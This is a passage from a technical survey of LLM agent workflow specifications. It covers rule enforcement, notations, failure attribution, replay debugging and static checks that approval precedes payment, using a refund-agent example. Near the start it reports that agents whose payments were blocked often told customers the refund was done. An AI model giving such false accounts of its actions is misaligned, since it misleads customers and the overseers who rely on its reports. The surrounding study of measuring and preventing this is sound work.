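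Reasoning closed much of the gap, and a stronger model closed all of it on a small sample. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning and only the transcript to work from, succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes when the plan omitted the sentence stating that each step happens only once, and in all 32 when the plan included it. Stating the rule clearly did as much for this model as enforcement did for weaker ones. But 32 successes in 32 episodes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%, which is far too high for unapproved payments.

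Most of enforcement's drawbacks come from the information the program acts on. When another model reworded the users' requests, the matching call still picked the right step about 98% of the time. Over 44 turns, however, its errors cut the success rate from 100% to 78% for enforcement and from 92% to 58% for directives. The transcript and checklist versions showed no significant change, since they don't use the matching call.

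An agent can also be unaware that the program refused its action. Of 86 actions that the program refused with the smaller model, 70 came with a reply that read as if the work were done. The refund agent, for example, would tell the customer that the money was on its way even though the program had blocked the payment. When the agent was told about the refusal in the same turn, none of 89 refusals came with such a reply.

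Two other benchmarks show when enforcement is worth these drawbacks. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, enforcement raised the success rate of Qwen3-235B from 39% to 54%, but showing the model the state without enforcement gave 52%. The smaller model rarely attempted forbidden changes on these tasks, and enforcement made no difference to its success rate. On PM-Bench, an agent has to recognise from free text when to carry out a planned action. Enforcing the matching call's judgement lowered the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%, and the program refused about 17 correct actions per run out of about 22 refused in total.

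Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement is worthwhile when failures are frequent and can be identified from the state alone. In the refund agent, this applies to rules such as the $100 limit, but not to judgements such as whether a message withdraws the request.

### Writing a new specification

A specification written by a model can fail at several stages. It may not parse, it may refer to a tool that doesn't exist, it may stop partway through a run, or it may run to the end and do the wrong thing. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, train models with a reward that has a separate term for each of these stages. Comparisons of notations often measure only the early stages.

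Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SEW*, compared five notations by having a model rewrite existing workflows for programming tasks. A revised version of the paper names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, so the results are more recent than the paper's date suggests. One of the notations, CoRE, puts each step on a line with its number, type, description and successor, for example:

```
Step 4:::Process:::Review Code:::next::Step 5
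```

The first measure below is how often the rewritten workflow was valid. The second is how often running it produced executable Python code.

| Notation | Valid workflow | Executable output |
|---|---|---|
| BPMN | 91.5% | 58.0% |
| Python | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| YAML | 83.5% | 60.5% |
| CoRE | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Pseudocode | 60.0% | 45.0% |

Python scores higher than YAML on the first measure but lower on the second. *SEW* concludes that CoRE is the best notation overall. However, the paper also states that the second rate can never exceed the first, because an invalid workflow can't complete the task, and CoRE's second rate is higher than its first. Perhaps the model that carried out the steps could follow files that a parser rejected. The second measure is also lenient, because code can run without solving the problem.

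An older experiment favours code more clearly. *ComfyBench* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on building workflows for ComfyUI, a program in which users connect nodes into pipelines that generate images and video. GPT-4o received a few example workflows and wrote its own as code, JSON or a list of elements. Across all 200 tasks, its workflow ran successfully in 101 cases with code, 74 with JSON and 73 with the list. It produced what the task required in 53, 41 and 37 cases respectively.

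However, Xue and colleagues used a small subset of Python-like syntax, mostly a series of function calls, rather than ordinary Python. A parser then converted this code into ComfyUI's JSON. The model had less to write than in JSON, and the style was familiar. As with *FlowBench*, the absolute scores are for GPT-4o, not current models.

Results also depend on when the model writes the specification. *FlowMind* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares letting the model solve a task with its tools first and then write the workflow from the trace with having it do both at once. It tests each finished workflow on new inputs, using its own set of 141 problems, also called FlowBench but unrelated to the earlier set.

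Separating the two stages helped the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, most. When it picked its actions one at a time, separation raised the share of problems it passed from 5.7% to 18.4%. Without separation, 133 of its 200 failures came from solving the task and then never writing the workflow. GPT-5 gained less. Separation raised its share from 32.6% to 35.5% (from 46 problems to 50) when it planned before acting, but lowered it from 26.2% to 23.4% when it didn't. These figures don't support *FlowMind*'s description of the improvement as consistent across models.

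The trace has to come from a successful run, because in tests with Qwen3-8B, workflows written after a failed run almost never passed. But one success is not enough to make the workflow general. GPT-5, in its best configuration, finished the run every time and wrote a valid workflow for 81% of the problems, yet only 35.5% passed.

### A familiar language or a small one

The main argument for having models write Python is that they were trained on far more of it than of any agent language. A model that writes AgentSPEX has to learn the keywords from documentation in its context. It may then use a similar format's syntax by mistake, such as `foreach` instead of `for_each`.

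The argument for a small language, as for PayPal's restricted pipelines, is that it rules out some faults. AgentSPEX, one such language, has little more than a dozen constructs. In Python, a model can write an exception handler that hides a failed payment, and nothing marks the handler as a mistake.

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers evidence in favor of the small language. In the paper, models write a short YAML description, and a compiler turns it into the JSON that the workflow platform needs. Between 99% and 100% of the JSON was valid, and compilation never failed on the models' YAML. The compiler also does mechanical work. For example, if a condition covers every value except a few, the model lists those few once and the compiler writes out the exclusions. The remaining errors were missing content and wrong values.

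Other projects use the same division of labour. In *Chat2Workflow* (2026), models write simplified JSON, which a program converts into YAML files for Dify and Coze, two commercial workflow platforms. *tok* (2026) lists several intermediate notations for BPMN and cites a benchmark in which 17 open models had great difficulty writing valid BPMN in its official XML format. The 91.5% for BPMN in *SEW* does not necessarily contradict this, because the example there is a short sequence of steps that uses very little of the standard.

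Training data alone doesn't explain these results. If models simply did best with the notation they had seen most, Python should have beaten BPMN in *SEW*, but the two were level. The code in *ComfyBench* did well, but it combined Python's style with the limits of a small language, so its result could support either explanation. Further training can also make a model more familiar with a notation. Guo and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to build and run workflows, and its accuracy rose from 32.1% to 37.1%, though the training covered more than the notation.

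Both arguments are largely about syntax and misused constructs, which are the smaller problem for current models. Structured output can make a model's JSON fit a schema, and Will Larson's team at Imprint found that Claude Code could nearly always turn a prompt into a script in one attempt. The larger problem is whether the specification describes the right procedure. A model can leave out the "unclear" answer whether it writes Python or YAML. A small language is still useful because a developer who must approve the result has less to check. None of these studies compared the behavior of the same agents written by a current model in full Python and in a small flow language.

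### Editing and answering questions

There is less evidence on how well models rewrite existing specifications. *SEW* measured rewriting, but with prompts for general improvement, so no particular change was right or wrong. Developers usually want one specific change and everything else left as it was.

*ADL* (Zeng and Yan, 2025) presents a YAML language for customer-service chatbots. An ADL file describes each agent, the functions it may use and the other agents it may call, while the Python functions are in separate files. The paper compares ADL with OpenAI's Swarm, a framework for declaring agents in Python code, and suggests that ADL could make debugging easier. Zeng and Yan's slides, *Transforming Agent-based Chatbots with Declarative Programming*, give an example in which someone asks whether a chatbot contains an infinite loop. For the ADL version, the answer is yes, because `transfer_money`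 calls `add_payee`, which calls `transfer_money` again. For the Swarm version, the answer is only that loops can occur with any agent that can both call the triage agent and be called by it.

The first answer is more useful because it shows a developer where to look. But this is a single example, and the slides don't name the model or show the two programs in full. The first answer may also be wrong, since the path shows that a loop is possible but not that it is infinite. A customer who wants to send money to someone new has to add that person first and then return to the transfer. If `add_payee` saves the new name, there is no reason to call it again on the second pass, and the loop ends.

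ADL does make one kind of infinite loop easy to write. A verification step with three attempts looks like this:

```yaml
steps:
  - label: retry
  - bot: "Please enter your code."
  - next: retry
    tries: 3
```

If a model deletes the last line while tidying the file, the file is still valid, but the number of attempts defaults to unlimited.

The redrafting loop in the refund flow is a harder case. It ends only because `draft` adds one to the count each time. If an edit removes `add: {drafts: 1}`, the count stays at zero and a reply that keeps failing the check is redrafted forever. The path from `check` back to `draft` is the same with or without the edit, so a model that only looks for circular paths would give the same answer for both versions. In the Python program, `for attempt in range(4)` sets the limit and does the counting in one line, so an edit can't easily remove one without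 the other.

As with human readers, a fair test needs equivalent agents in both notations. Researchers would plant the same fault in both versions of some pairs, leave other pairs free of faults to count false alarms, and ask current models to find and repair any faults. They would also need to check that each repair left the rest of the agent's behaviour unchanged. The models should also be allowed to run the agents, since a coding agent that suspects an endless loop can test for one by setting up a reply that always fails the check and counting the drafts.

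## Error locality

Error locality is how close a failure appears to the part of the specification that a developer has to change. Supporters of each form claim it as an advantage. Zhu and colleagues, who developed SemaClaw, credit graph-structured execution with "fault locality". Qi and colleagues, who favour Python, write that a failure "localizes to a named call's return value".

These claims mix four tasks: noticing a failure, finding the step that caused it, keeping the agent from passing a bad result to later steps, and repairing the fault without breaking cases that used to work. A notation can help with one of these tasks and not with another. An exception, for example, stops a bad value from spreading, but the line that raises it may be far from the fault.

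### A payment that policy forbids

Suppose the shop refunds faulty goods for 30 days after delivery and exchanges them for 60. On 5 December, a customer writes about a broken $80 kettle that arrived on 21 October, 45 days earlier. The policy allows only an exchange, but the agent refunds the $80. Because the amount is under $100, no member of staff sees it. The start of the flow's trace might look like this:

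```
classify     is_refund: true
find         order: kettle, $80, delivered 21 October
decide       decision: yes, "Faulty goods are covered"
inbox        new_messages: none
withdrawal   withdrawn: false
pay          payment: $80
```

Every node finished normally, with an output of the right type. The error may first show at `check`, where the model compares the draft reply with the policy and rejects it. By then the payment has been made, and no wording can make the reply fit both the payment and the policy, so a person takes over after four drafts. A developer who looks for the failing node finds `check`, which worked as intended.

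At least four different faults could produce this payment.

The classifying prompt may be too loose, because the model classified a customer's request to exchange the kettle as a refund request. At `decide`, the model then found the rule on exchanges and reasonably answered that the policy covers the case.

The customer may instead have asked for money, in which case the policy prompt is at fault. It contains the delivery date but not today's date, so the model answered "yes" without the information needed to work out that 45 days had passed.

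A wrong branch condition has the same effect. The customer disputes the delivery date, so the model returns "unclear". The developer wrote `decision.covered == "no"` instead of `decision.covered != "yes"`, so unclear cases go on to payment.

Finally, a step may have overwritten a value. Suppose a developer added a fraud check between `find` and `decide` that looks up the customer's latest order and saves its delivery date, 30 November, as `order.delivered`. The model then receives that date instead of the kettle's delivery date, and its "yes" is correct for the date it received.

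| Fault | Prompt-only transcript | Python with logged calls | Flow trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying prompt | The model treats a swap as a refund, perhaps without comment | `ask` returned `True` for a message about a swap | `classify` saved `true` |
| Policy prompt | The model calls the kettle covered; today's date appears nowhere | The logged prompt lacks today's date | The filled-in template of `decide` lacks today's date |
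| Branch condition | No condition to inspect; the model writes that the case is unclear, then pays | "unclear", then the payment call | `decide` saved "unclear", then the run went to `inbox` |
| Overwritten value | Both dates; the model used the wrong one | `find_order` returned 21 October, but the next prompt contains 30 November | The fraud check's update changed `order.delivered` |

None of these faults produces a Python stack trace, because Python prints one only when the program raises an exception. The developer could make `pay_refund` raise an exception for goods delivered more than 30 days ago. The stack trace would then show the line that raised the exception and the line in `handle` that called `pay_refund`. It would omit the classifying and policy calls because they would already have returned, and a stack trace lists only unfinished calls.

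The new check would still be worth having because it stops all four faults before any money moves, in every version of the agent. But it has to read the delivery date from the shop's database, because the overwritten date in `order` would pass.

The prompt-only transcript can be the easiest to read because it may include a reason for the model's decision, though that reason isn't always the real one. The prompt-only version is harder to repair because every call includes the whole prompt. A new sentence about exchanges could also change how the model words its replies or when it asks for approval. In the Python and flow versions, only the classifying call uses a new classifying prompt.

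### What a graph adds to a list of calls

A developer can identify the failed step from a graph if the step crashed or produced malformed output. If `find_order` can't reach the database, the engine stops at the `find` step. Python is equally useful in this case because it reports the line number. Python code can also keep a failure from affecting other steps. In Qi and colleagues' example, a program reviews code with one agent per file. If one review fails, the program can retry it, send it to a stronger model or mark the file as unreviewed, without affecting the other reviews. This works only when the program can detect that a review has failed.

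A plausible but wrong output gets past the node that produced it. The developer can follow the trace back from the payment through `withdrawal`, `inbox`, `decide`, `find` and `classify`, but the fault could be in any of these nodes or in the edges between them. A Python log shows the same possible sources of the fault in the same order if each judgement has its own function. In the Python version of the refund agent, every judgement goes through `ask`, so the log would be a series of `ask` entries that the developer would have to tell apart by their prompts.

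In a flow, the developer gets the names without extra work, but the record of the state is more valuable. Nodes change the state by returning updates, so the engine can log each change with the node that made it, and a search for `order.delivered` shows that the fraud check changed it. In Python, `order.delivered = latest.delivered` is an ordinary assignment, which a log of calls doesn't include. The developer sees one date returned and another in the next prompt, and has to read the code in between. If the developer makes `order` immutable, however, the assignment raises an exception on the faulty line.

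The templates and `save_as` lines also show which node reads which value. A tool can use them to determine that nothing saved by `inbox` or `withdrawal` reaches `decide`, which leaves fewer nodes to check when a policy decision is wrong.

How often a failure appears away from its cause depends on the agent. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 307 failures from ten flows on Dify and Coze, all but 14 from the researchers' own runs. Three annotators looked for the earliest node whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In 32% of cases, the failure appeared at a different node. This share was about 40% for faults in model nodes and 45% for faults in branches and other control nodes. In more than 10% of all cases, the two nodes were separated by more than 40% of the flow's length.

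So the claim for graphs held in about two-thirds of these failures. Ma and colleagues also had a model search for the faulty node, using the trace and the flow's configuration. The model was right 46.3% of the time, or 65.8% when it could also correct a suspect's output and rerun the flow. Blaming the node where the failure appeared would have been right 68% of the time, if the developer could tell which node that was.

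### Tracing failures to steps

The best-known benchmark for this task is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The step to find is:

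`t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }`

For the customer who wanted a swap, correcting either `classify` or `decide` would have prevented the payment. If preventing the payment counts as success, the formula selects `classify` because it comes earlier.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. With GPT-4o, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was correct in 53.5% of runs, but the best method for identifying the step was correct in only 14.2%. All methods had close to zero accuracy on runs of more than 90 steps.

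Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7% accuracy on the same 184 runs with the model GLM-5.2. In its method, a model reconstructs a graph of which steps used which earlier results, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through it. Without the graphs, accuracy fell to 36.4%. Even with them, it was only 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps.

A graph therefore adds about 16 points here, but the method builds it from the trace, so it would work for a Python agent too. Its links also differ in meaning from a flow's edges, which give the permitted order of steps. The closest equivalent in a flow definition is the list of values each node reads and saves. An engine could supply those links exactly, whereas Deng and colleagues need a model to infer them.

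Finding a fault takes more than the order and status of the steps. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, generated 216 faulty runs in which one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record. Later steps correctly update that record until a final check fails, much like the case of the overwritten delivery date. With the full trace, five current models found the origin in 33.8% to 97.2% of runs. Given only each step's type and status and the links between steps, they still detected most failures but never found the origin.

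Zhu and Pu also removed one kind of information at a time. Every model scored zero when the content of decisions was hidden. The test's design partly explains this, because the faulty runs come in pairs that look identical without that content. When the links between steps were removed instead, the models still scored between 56.2% and 100%, and some scored higher than they had with the links. The order of the steps remained visible, which probably made up for most of the loss.

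The input to each call also helps locate a fault. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on 220 failed runs from three agent systems. With only the outputs of each step, it found the faulty step in 17% of runs. Adding each call's input and the system's configuration and code raised this to 30%, and rerunning suspicious steps raised it to 33%. In one of the systems, accuracy was 8% for faults in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. A developer who logs only the model's replies would miss the fault in the policy prompt, whether the agent is specified in Python or in a flow definition.

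Scores on some newer benchmarks are too high. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by injecting one error into a successful run, according to *ReCast* (2026). Deng and colleagues report scores of up to 80.3% on a sample of its text runs. But in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that injected errors are often easy to spot. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple classifier that reads one step's words at a time picked the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs. On another benchmark, a similar classifier scored 65.7% on injected errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but 20.0% on natural failures, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. The results on natural failures are a better guide to debugging a real agent.

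Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. Suppose the model drafts a reply with the wrong amount and `check` lets it through. The fault is in `draft` by Zhang and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues would blame `check`, because the run could still have succeeded until `check`, the step responsible for catching the error, missed it. A developer might sensibly change either prompt.

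Even when the step where an error occurred is correctly identified, the text that needs changing may be somewhere else. *TRACE* (2026) therefore records the source of each fault it injects. In one example, a skill file gives $50,000 as the limit for the standard payment route, although the current limit is $25,000. The agent sends a $45,000 invoice down the wrong route and in two steps ignores signs that it needs further review. The outdated sentence in the skill file needs changing, not the steps, and the label gives that sentence with its file and section.

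### Where the bugs are

Studies of bugs disagree about whether prompts or code are the main problem, largely because they collect different failures. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, classified 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in LLM agents. These are the shares of the main types on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and in GitHub projects:

| Type of bug | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
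|---|---|---|
| Logic | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| Library or API | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| Configuration | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Wrong arguments | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Prompt | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Parsing the model's output | 3.6% | 0.5% |

Missing or incorrect control flow caused 23% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 41% of those on GitHub. Crashes were the most common effect, at 60.6% and 47.0%, while incorrect output accounted for 16.6% and 14.9%. By these figures, developers would often have an error message and a line number to start from.

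But people ask for help when they have an error message to paste. They rarely post on Stack Overflow about a prompt that leads to one wrong refund in fifty. In the finished flows that Ma and colleagues ran, model nodes caused more than half of the failures, and nodes with ordinary code caused very few. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) includes 400 failed runs from τ²-bench, whose customer-service tasks resemble the refund agent's. Reasoning errors caused 60.7% of those failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) likewise found that the academic literature emphasises planning and reasoning, while reports on GitHub are mostly about execution, tools and infrastructure.

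The two accounts are consistent if developers mostly encounter code and library bugs while building an agent and model errors once it is running. In that case, stack traces would help most during development, and records of each call's context would matter more afterwards.

Some bugs belong to both groups. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) uses reports from four projects, including Codex and LangChain, to look for bugs that appear only after a particular model response. The refund agent's wrong branch condition is one of these bugs. It is an ordinary coding mistake that stays hidden until the model answers "unclear".

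### Revising the weak node with PROTEA

PROTEA, a tool from Sony, uses a graph to help developers find and revise a weak prompt. According to *PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026), teams usually have correct answers only for the end of a workflow. A model therefore works backwards from the correct final answer and writes, for each node, an output that would have given the following nodes what they needed. A second model call scores the node's real output against this expected one, from 0 to 1. By default, the interface marks a node as passed at 0.8 or above and as failed below 0.55.

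The developer selects a marked node, reads the reason for its score and edits a suggested new prompt. PROTEA then reruns the whole workflow on the same tests.

In a five-node workflow that checks documents against company rules, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 83.9% over several rounds of revision. In a six-node workflow that recommends products, the share of cases with a suitable item among the top five rose from 0.30 to 0.38. Both are internal Sony projects, and the first was tested on only several dozen documents. No other group of developers revised the same prompts without PROTEA, so the gains may come from the extra rounds of testing and editing. Kawamura and colleagues also don't report how often the marked node was the faulty one.

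In a test of PROTEA's automatic mode on five workflows with deliberately minimal prompts, scores rose in four, in one case from 0.186 to 0.800. The comparison favours PROTEA because it sets the best of three rounds against the average of three runs without changes. Six experienced developers who tried the tool liked seeing likely problem nodes on the graph, but the study didn't measure whether they found faults faster.

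PROTEA would probably help with the refund agent's policy prompt. Given the correct outcome, it would set "no" as the expected output of `decide`, mark the node and suggest a change to its prompt. It might do the same if the branch condition were wrong, because `decide` returned "unclear" where "no" was expected. The new prompt might fix this customer's case but leave the faulty edge in place for the next one. PROTEA suggests changes only to prompts. It also accepts only workflows without loops, so the redrafting loop would have to be removed first. Its method doesn't depend on a YAML file, since it can import LangGraph graphs.

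### Changing one prompt at a time

Selective replay, as in AgentSPEX, lets a developer test whether a new prompt changes the outcome. Suppose the developer adds today's date to the policy prompt. The engine replays `classify` and `find` from the saved trace and runs the rest live, 20 times with the old prompt and 20 times with the new one. A dummy version of `pay_refund` records each call without moving money.

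Say the agent pays in 14 of the 20 runs with the old prompt and in none with the new one. In a full rerun, `classify` might sometimes have sent the customer to ordinary support, which would have reduced the number of payments regardless of the prompt. Even with no payments in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so the shop still needs the check in `pay_refund`.

The developer can test a suspected step in the same way, by replacing its recorded output with the correct value and running the remaining steps. If the forbidden payment disappears when `classify` returns `false`, the classifying prompt is a good place to start. Wang and colleagues describe replay as a way to isolate changes to both prompts and control flow, so it would also work for testing the faulty branch condition.

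To find out whether a repair broke other cases, the developer has to run the whole agent on a set of saved cases that includes refunds it should pay, as Kawamura and colleagues do after each revision. If the new prompt is stricter about dates, for example, the agent may start refusing valid requests made on day 29, and replaying one customer's case won't reveal this.

Replay also works in Python, but it loses most of its value with a prompt-only agent. The developer can reload the conversation up to the policy decision, but the revised instructions belong at the top of the context. The model took every recorded step under the old instructions and might have acted differently under the new ones.

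## Checking a specification before it runs

A checker can answer some questions about the refund agent from the flow definition, without calling a model. It assumes that the model could give any of the allowed answers at each judgement, and it examines every path that could result. If every path to a payment includes a withdrawal check, then no customer's message can make the agent pay without one, provided that the engine and the functions work as intended.

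### Three searches of the graph

To find out whether every step can run, the checker starts at `classify`, follows all the edges and marks each node it reaches. In the refund flow, it marks all twelve nodes. An unmarked node is usually one a developer added but forgot to connect.

To find loops without an exit, the checker searches backwards from the final nodes, `send`, `person` and `support`. If the forward search reached a node but the backward search did not, a run that enters that node can never finish properly. The redrafting loop passes because `check` has edges to `send` and `person`. But this only shows that an exit exists, and the flow would pass even without the line that counts the drafts. To prove that the loop ends, the checker needs a quantity that falls on every pass and has a lower limit. Here that quantity is `4 − drafts`, which falls by one whenever `draft` runs. When `4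 − drafts` reaches zero, the edge back to `draft` closes.

The third search looks for values that a node might read before any node has written them. Let In(n) be the keys that are sure to have a value when node n starts, and let w(p) be the keys that node p saves. The predecessors of n are the nodes with an edge to n. Then:

`In(n) = ∩ ( In(p) ∪ w(p) )   over all predecessors p of n`

For the start node, In contains the run's inputs and the initial values in `state`. The `draft` node reads `approved`, but a run can go straight from `decide` to `draft`, skipping `approve`. The flow passes this check only because it gives `approved` an initial value. If a developer deletes that value, the intersection no longer contains `approved` and the checker reports the fault.

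### Whether approval always comes before payment

Compilers answer questions of this kind with dominance. A node d dominates a node n if every path from the start to n passes through d. The set of nodes that dominate n is:

`Dom(start) = {start}`

`Dom(n) = {n} ∪ ( ∩ Dom(p) )   over all predecessors p of n`

Because the graph contains a loop, one pass may not be enough. The checker first sets Dom(n) to the full set of nodes for every node except the start, then applies the formula repeatedly until no set changes. For the nodes on the way to a payment, the result is:

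| Node | Predecessors | Dominators, besides the node itself |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | `classify` | `classify` |
| `decide` | `find` | `classify`, `find` |
| `approve` | `decide` | `classify`, `find`, `decide` |
| `inbox` | `decide`, `approve` | `classify`, `find`, `decide` |
| `withdrawal` | `inbox` | `classify`, `find`, `decide`, `inbox` |
| `pay` | `withdrawal` | `classify`, `find`, `decide`, `inbox`, `withdrawal` |

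`withdrawal` dominates `pay`, so the agent never pays without checking for a withdrawal. `approve` doesn't dominate `pay`, because small refunds go straight from `decide` to `inbox`. The calculation excludes `approve` from Dom(`inbox`) because it belongs to Dom(`approve`) but not to Dom(`decide`).

So the correct flow fails the check, and a dangerous flow can fail it in the same way. Suppose a developer moves the edge `{to: inbox}` above `{if: order.amount > 100, to: approve}`. The engine follows the first edge whose condition holds, so every refund now skips approval. The Dom sets don't change, because the nodes and edges are the same.

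*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts graphs from four Python frameworks and has an optional test for missing approvals. The test deletes every node where a person decides, then searches the graph from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, Agentproof prints the path. This gives the same answer as dominance when there is one approval node, but a more accurate one when two approval nodes are on alternative routes. In that case every path to the payment passes through an approval, but neither node dominates the payment, so checking each node for dominance would wrongly report a missing approval.

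Agentproof ignores the conditions on edges, so it would report the small-refund path as a fault. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can report impossible paths, and they haven't measured how often it does. By default, Agentproof identifies a human step in LangGraph by the word "human" in the node's name, so it would classify `approve` as a model call and report large refunds as unapproved too.

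Agentproof's small language for rules about the order of steps has a more serious problem. Its sample rule for software deployments, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, puts the approval after the deployment. As the arrow is defined, a run breaks the rule only if it deploys a second time without an approval in between. A shop that copied this pattern for refunds would allow an unapproved payment in every run.

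### Including the $100 condition

The developer could give the flow two payment nodes, `pay_small` and `pay_large`. But if both routes still meet at `inbox`, the graph contains a path from `decide` through `inbox` to `pay_large`, and the check fails again. For `approve` to dominate `pay_large`, the developer has to duplicate `inbox` and `withdrawal` as well, which takes the flow from 12 nodes to 15. The check still doesn't cover the value of the limit. If someone types the limit as 1000 instead of 100, an $800 refund goes to `pay_small`, so the function behind that node has to refuse large amounts.

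Alternatively, the checker can read the conditions. Only `find` writes `order`, so the amount stays fixed for the rest of the run, and the checker can analyse large and small refunds separately. For a large refund, it removes the edge from `decide` to `inbox`, because the engine would always take the edge to `approve` first. `approve` is then the only predecessor of `inbox` and dominates `pay`.

But dominance shows only that the agent asked staff, who may have said no. So the checker also deletes the edge that leaves `approve` after a "yes" and confirms that a large refund can no longer reach `pay`. This check also catches the mistake of the developer who swapped the two edges leaving `approve`.

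Amounts can take any number of values, so a checker can't try them all. *A Holistic Approach for Soundness Verification of Decision-Aware Process Models (extended version)* (De Leoni, Felli and Montali, 2018) solves this problem for Petri nets with data. In its example, a bank may reconsider a rejected loan request only if the amount exceeds 15,000 euros. If conditions compare variables only with constants, they give the same result for every amount between two neighbouring constants, so the checker needs only one amount from each range. For the refund flow, $50, $100 and $150 would be enough. The process then has a finite number of states, which an existing tool can search.

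If steps can do arithmetic on the variables, the problem becomes undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every process. The refund flow does such arithmetic when it adds one to `drafts`. But `drafts` never exceeds 4, so a checker can go through its five possible values.

### Undecidable questions about Python

General Python programs have no such restrictions. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for any Python program, whether it ever pays without approval. Someone could then give it this program, in which `any_program` contains no payments or approvals of its own:

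```python
any_program()
pay_refund(order)
```

The program pays without approval exactly when `any_program` finishes normally. The algorithm could therefore work out whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right about many. The refund agent's `handle` function has plain branches and one loop with a fixed number of rounds, so a tool can draw its control flow as a graph and analyse it much like the flow definition. The tool would have more trouble analysing a line such as `getattr(tools, name)(order)`, where a model supplies `name` during the run, because the line could call any function in `tools`. Flow formats are also hard to check once they allow unlimited loops and arithmetic. The restrictions in a flow format, rather than its YAML syntax,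 make a specification checkable, and a developer can follow the same restrictions in Python.

Many Python agents contain a fixed graph. A LangGraph program, for example, builds its graph before the agent starts, so a tool can inspect the graph without interpreting all the code that built it.

### Faults found in existing workflows

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, present Apsis, a checker of this kind that supports six frameworks. It translates each workflow into a common format that records the steps, edges and shared state. The format also records facts that the graph's shape doesn't show, such as which inputs a step requires and how simultaneous writes to a key are merged. Twelve detectors then look for fault patterns, such as a loop without an exit. Chen and colleagues cite one such loop, between an analysing agent and a verifying agent,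 that ran up a $47,000 bill.

They collected 861 reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 as faults in a workflow's logic. About three quarters of these don't show in the nodes and edges alone. For the main test, they took 135 faulty workflows, each with its corrected version, and compared Apsis with other methods:

| Method | Faulty workflows reported | Corrected workflows wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
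| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser, extended to read graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% |
| Apsis | 84% | 8% |

The frameworks' own checks scored zero partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. When a framework rejects a faulty graph at once, the developer usually fixes it without filing a report. The models had to judge from the source text alone, without tools, and newer models may do better.

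Of the workflows that Apsis reported, 91% were faulty. This share depends on the test set, in which half of all workflows are faulty. If only 5% of a company's workflows had such a fault, the same error rates would give:

`(0.05 × 0.84) / (0.05 × 0.84 + 0.95 × 0.08) ≈ 0.36`

About one report in three would then be right. That may still be worth a developer's time, since an analysis takes less than a second. The rates could also be worse on unfamiliar workflows, because the fault categories came from 31 reports in the same collection as the test cases.

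The results from real projects are more convincing. Apsis found 36 previously unknown faults in more than 40 open-source projects. The maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One example from NVIDIA ran several summarising steps in parallel, and all of them wrote to the same key without a rule for merging the results. It worked until a batch was large enough for two steps to write at once. In another NVIDIA example, a node had both an unconditional edge and a conditional one, and the engine followed both. In a third, an agent returned its final revision without sending it back to the reviewer. Chen and colleagues don't report how many false alarms Apsis raised in these projects.

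None of the twelve detectors checks for a payment made without approval. The shop's policy determines whether a payment needs approval, so the shop would have to write that rule itself.

### Restricting the graph further

A proof about a graph holds only while the graph stays the same. Some frameworks let a program add nodes during a run, and Xavier and colleagues point out that the checker then has to examine the new graph as well.

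Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes Graph Harness, a design in which a planner writes a graph without loops that nobody can alter while it runs. If a step fails, the engine retries it, then tries a local repair. The planner may write a new version of the graph only if both fail. A run of one version always ends, because the graph has no loops and retries are limited.

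In exchange, the design doesn't let a step expand into a new graph, a failure send the run back to an earlier step, or the engine try two alternatives at once and keep the first that works. The last restriction seems to conflict with Wei's own main example, in which an agent tries two patches for a bug in parallel and keeps whichever succeeds first. The refund flow would have to drop the edge from `check` back to `draft`. A developer could write out the four drafts and four checks as separate nodes, making 18 nodes in all, or put the loop inside one node, where the checker can't examine it.

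Graph Harness is a proposal without an implementation or test results, so it doesn't show how much these losses matter in practice. The validation step in Wei's example checks that the plan has no loops, that every step is reachable and that the branches join up properly, so a plan that leaves out approval would pass. But the checker could also test each version for dominance before the engine runs it. A model could then write the plan without being able to skip the approval.

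### Conditions before and after each step

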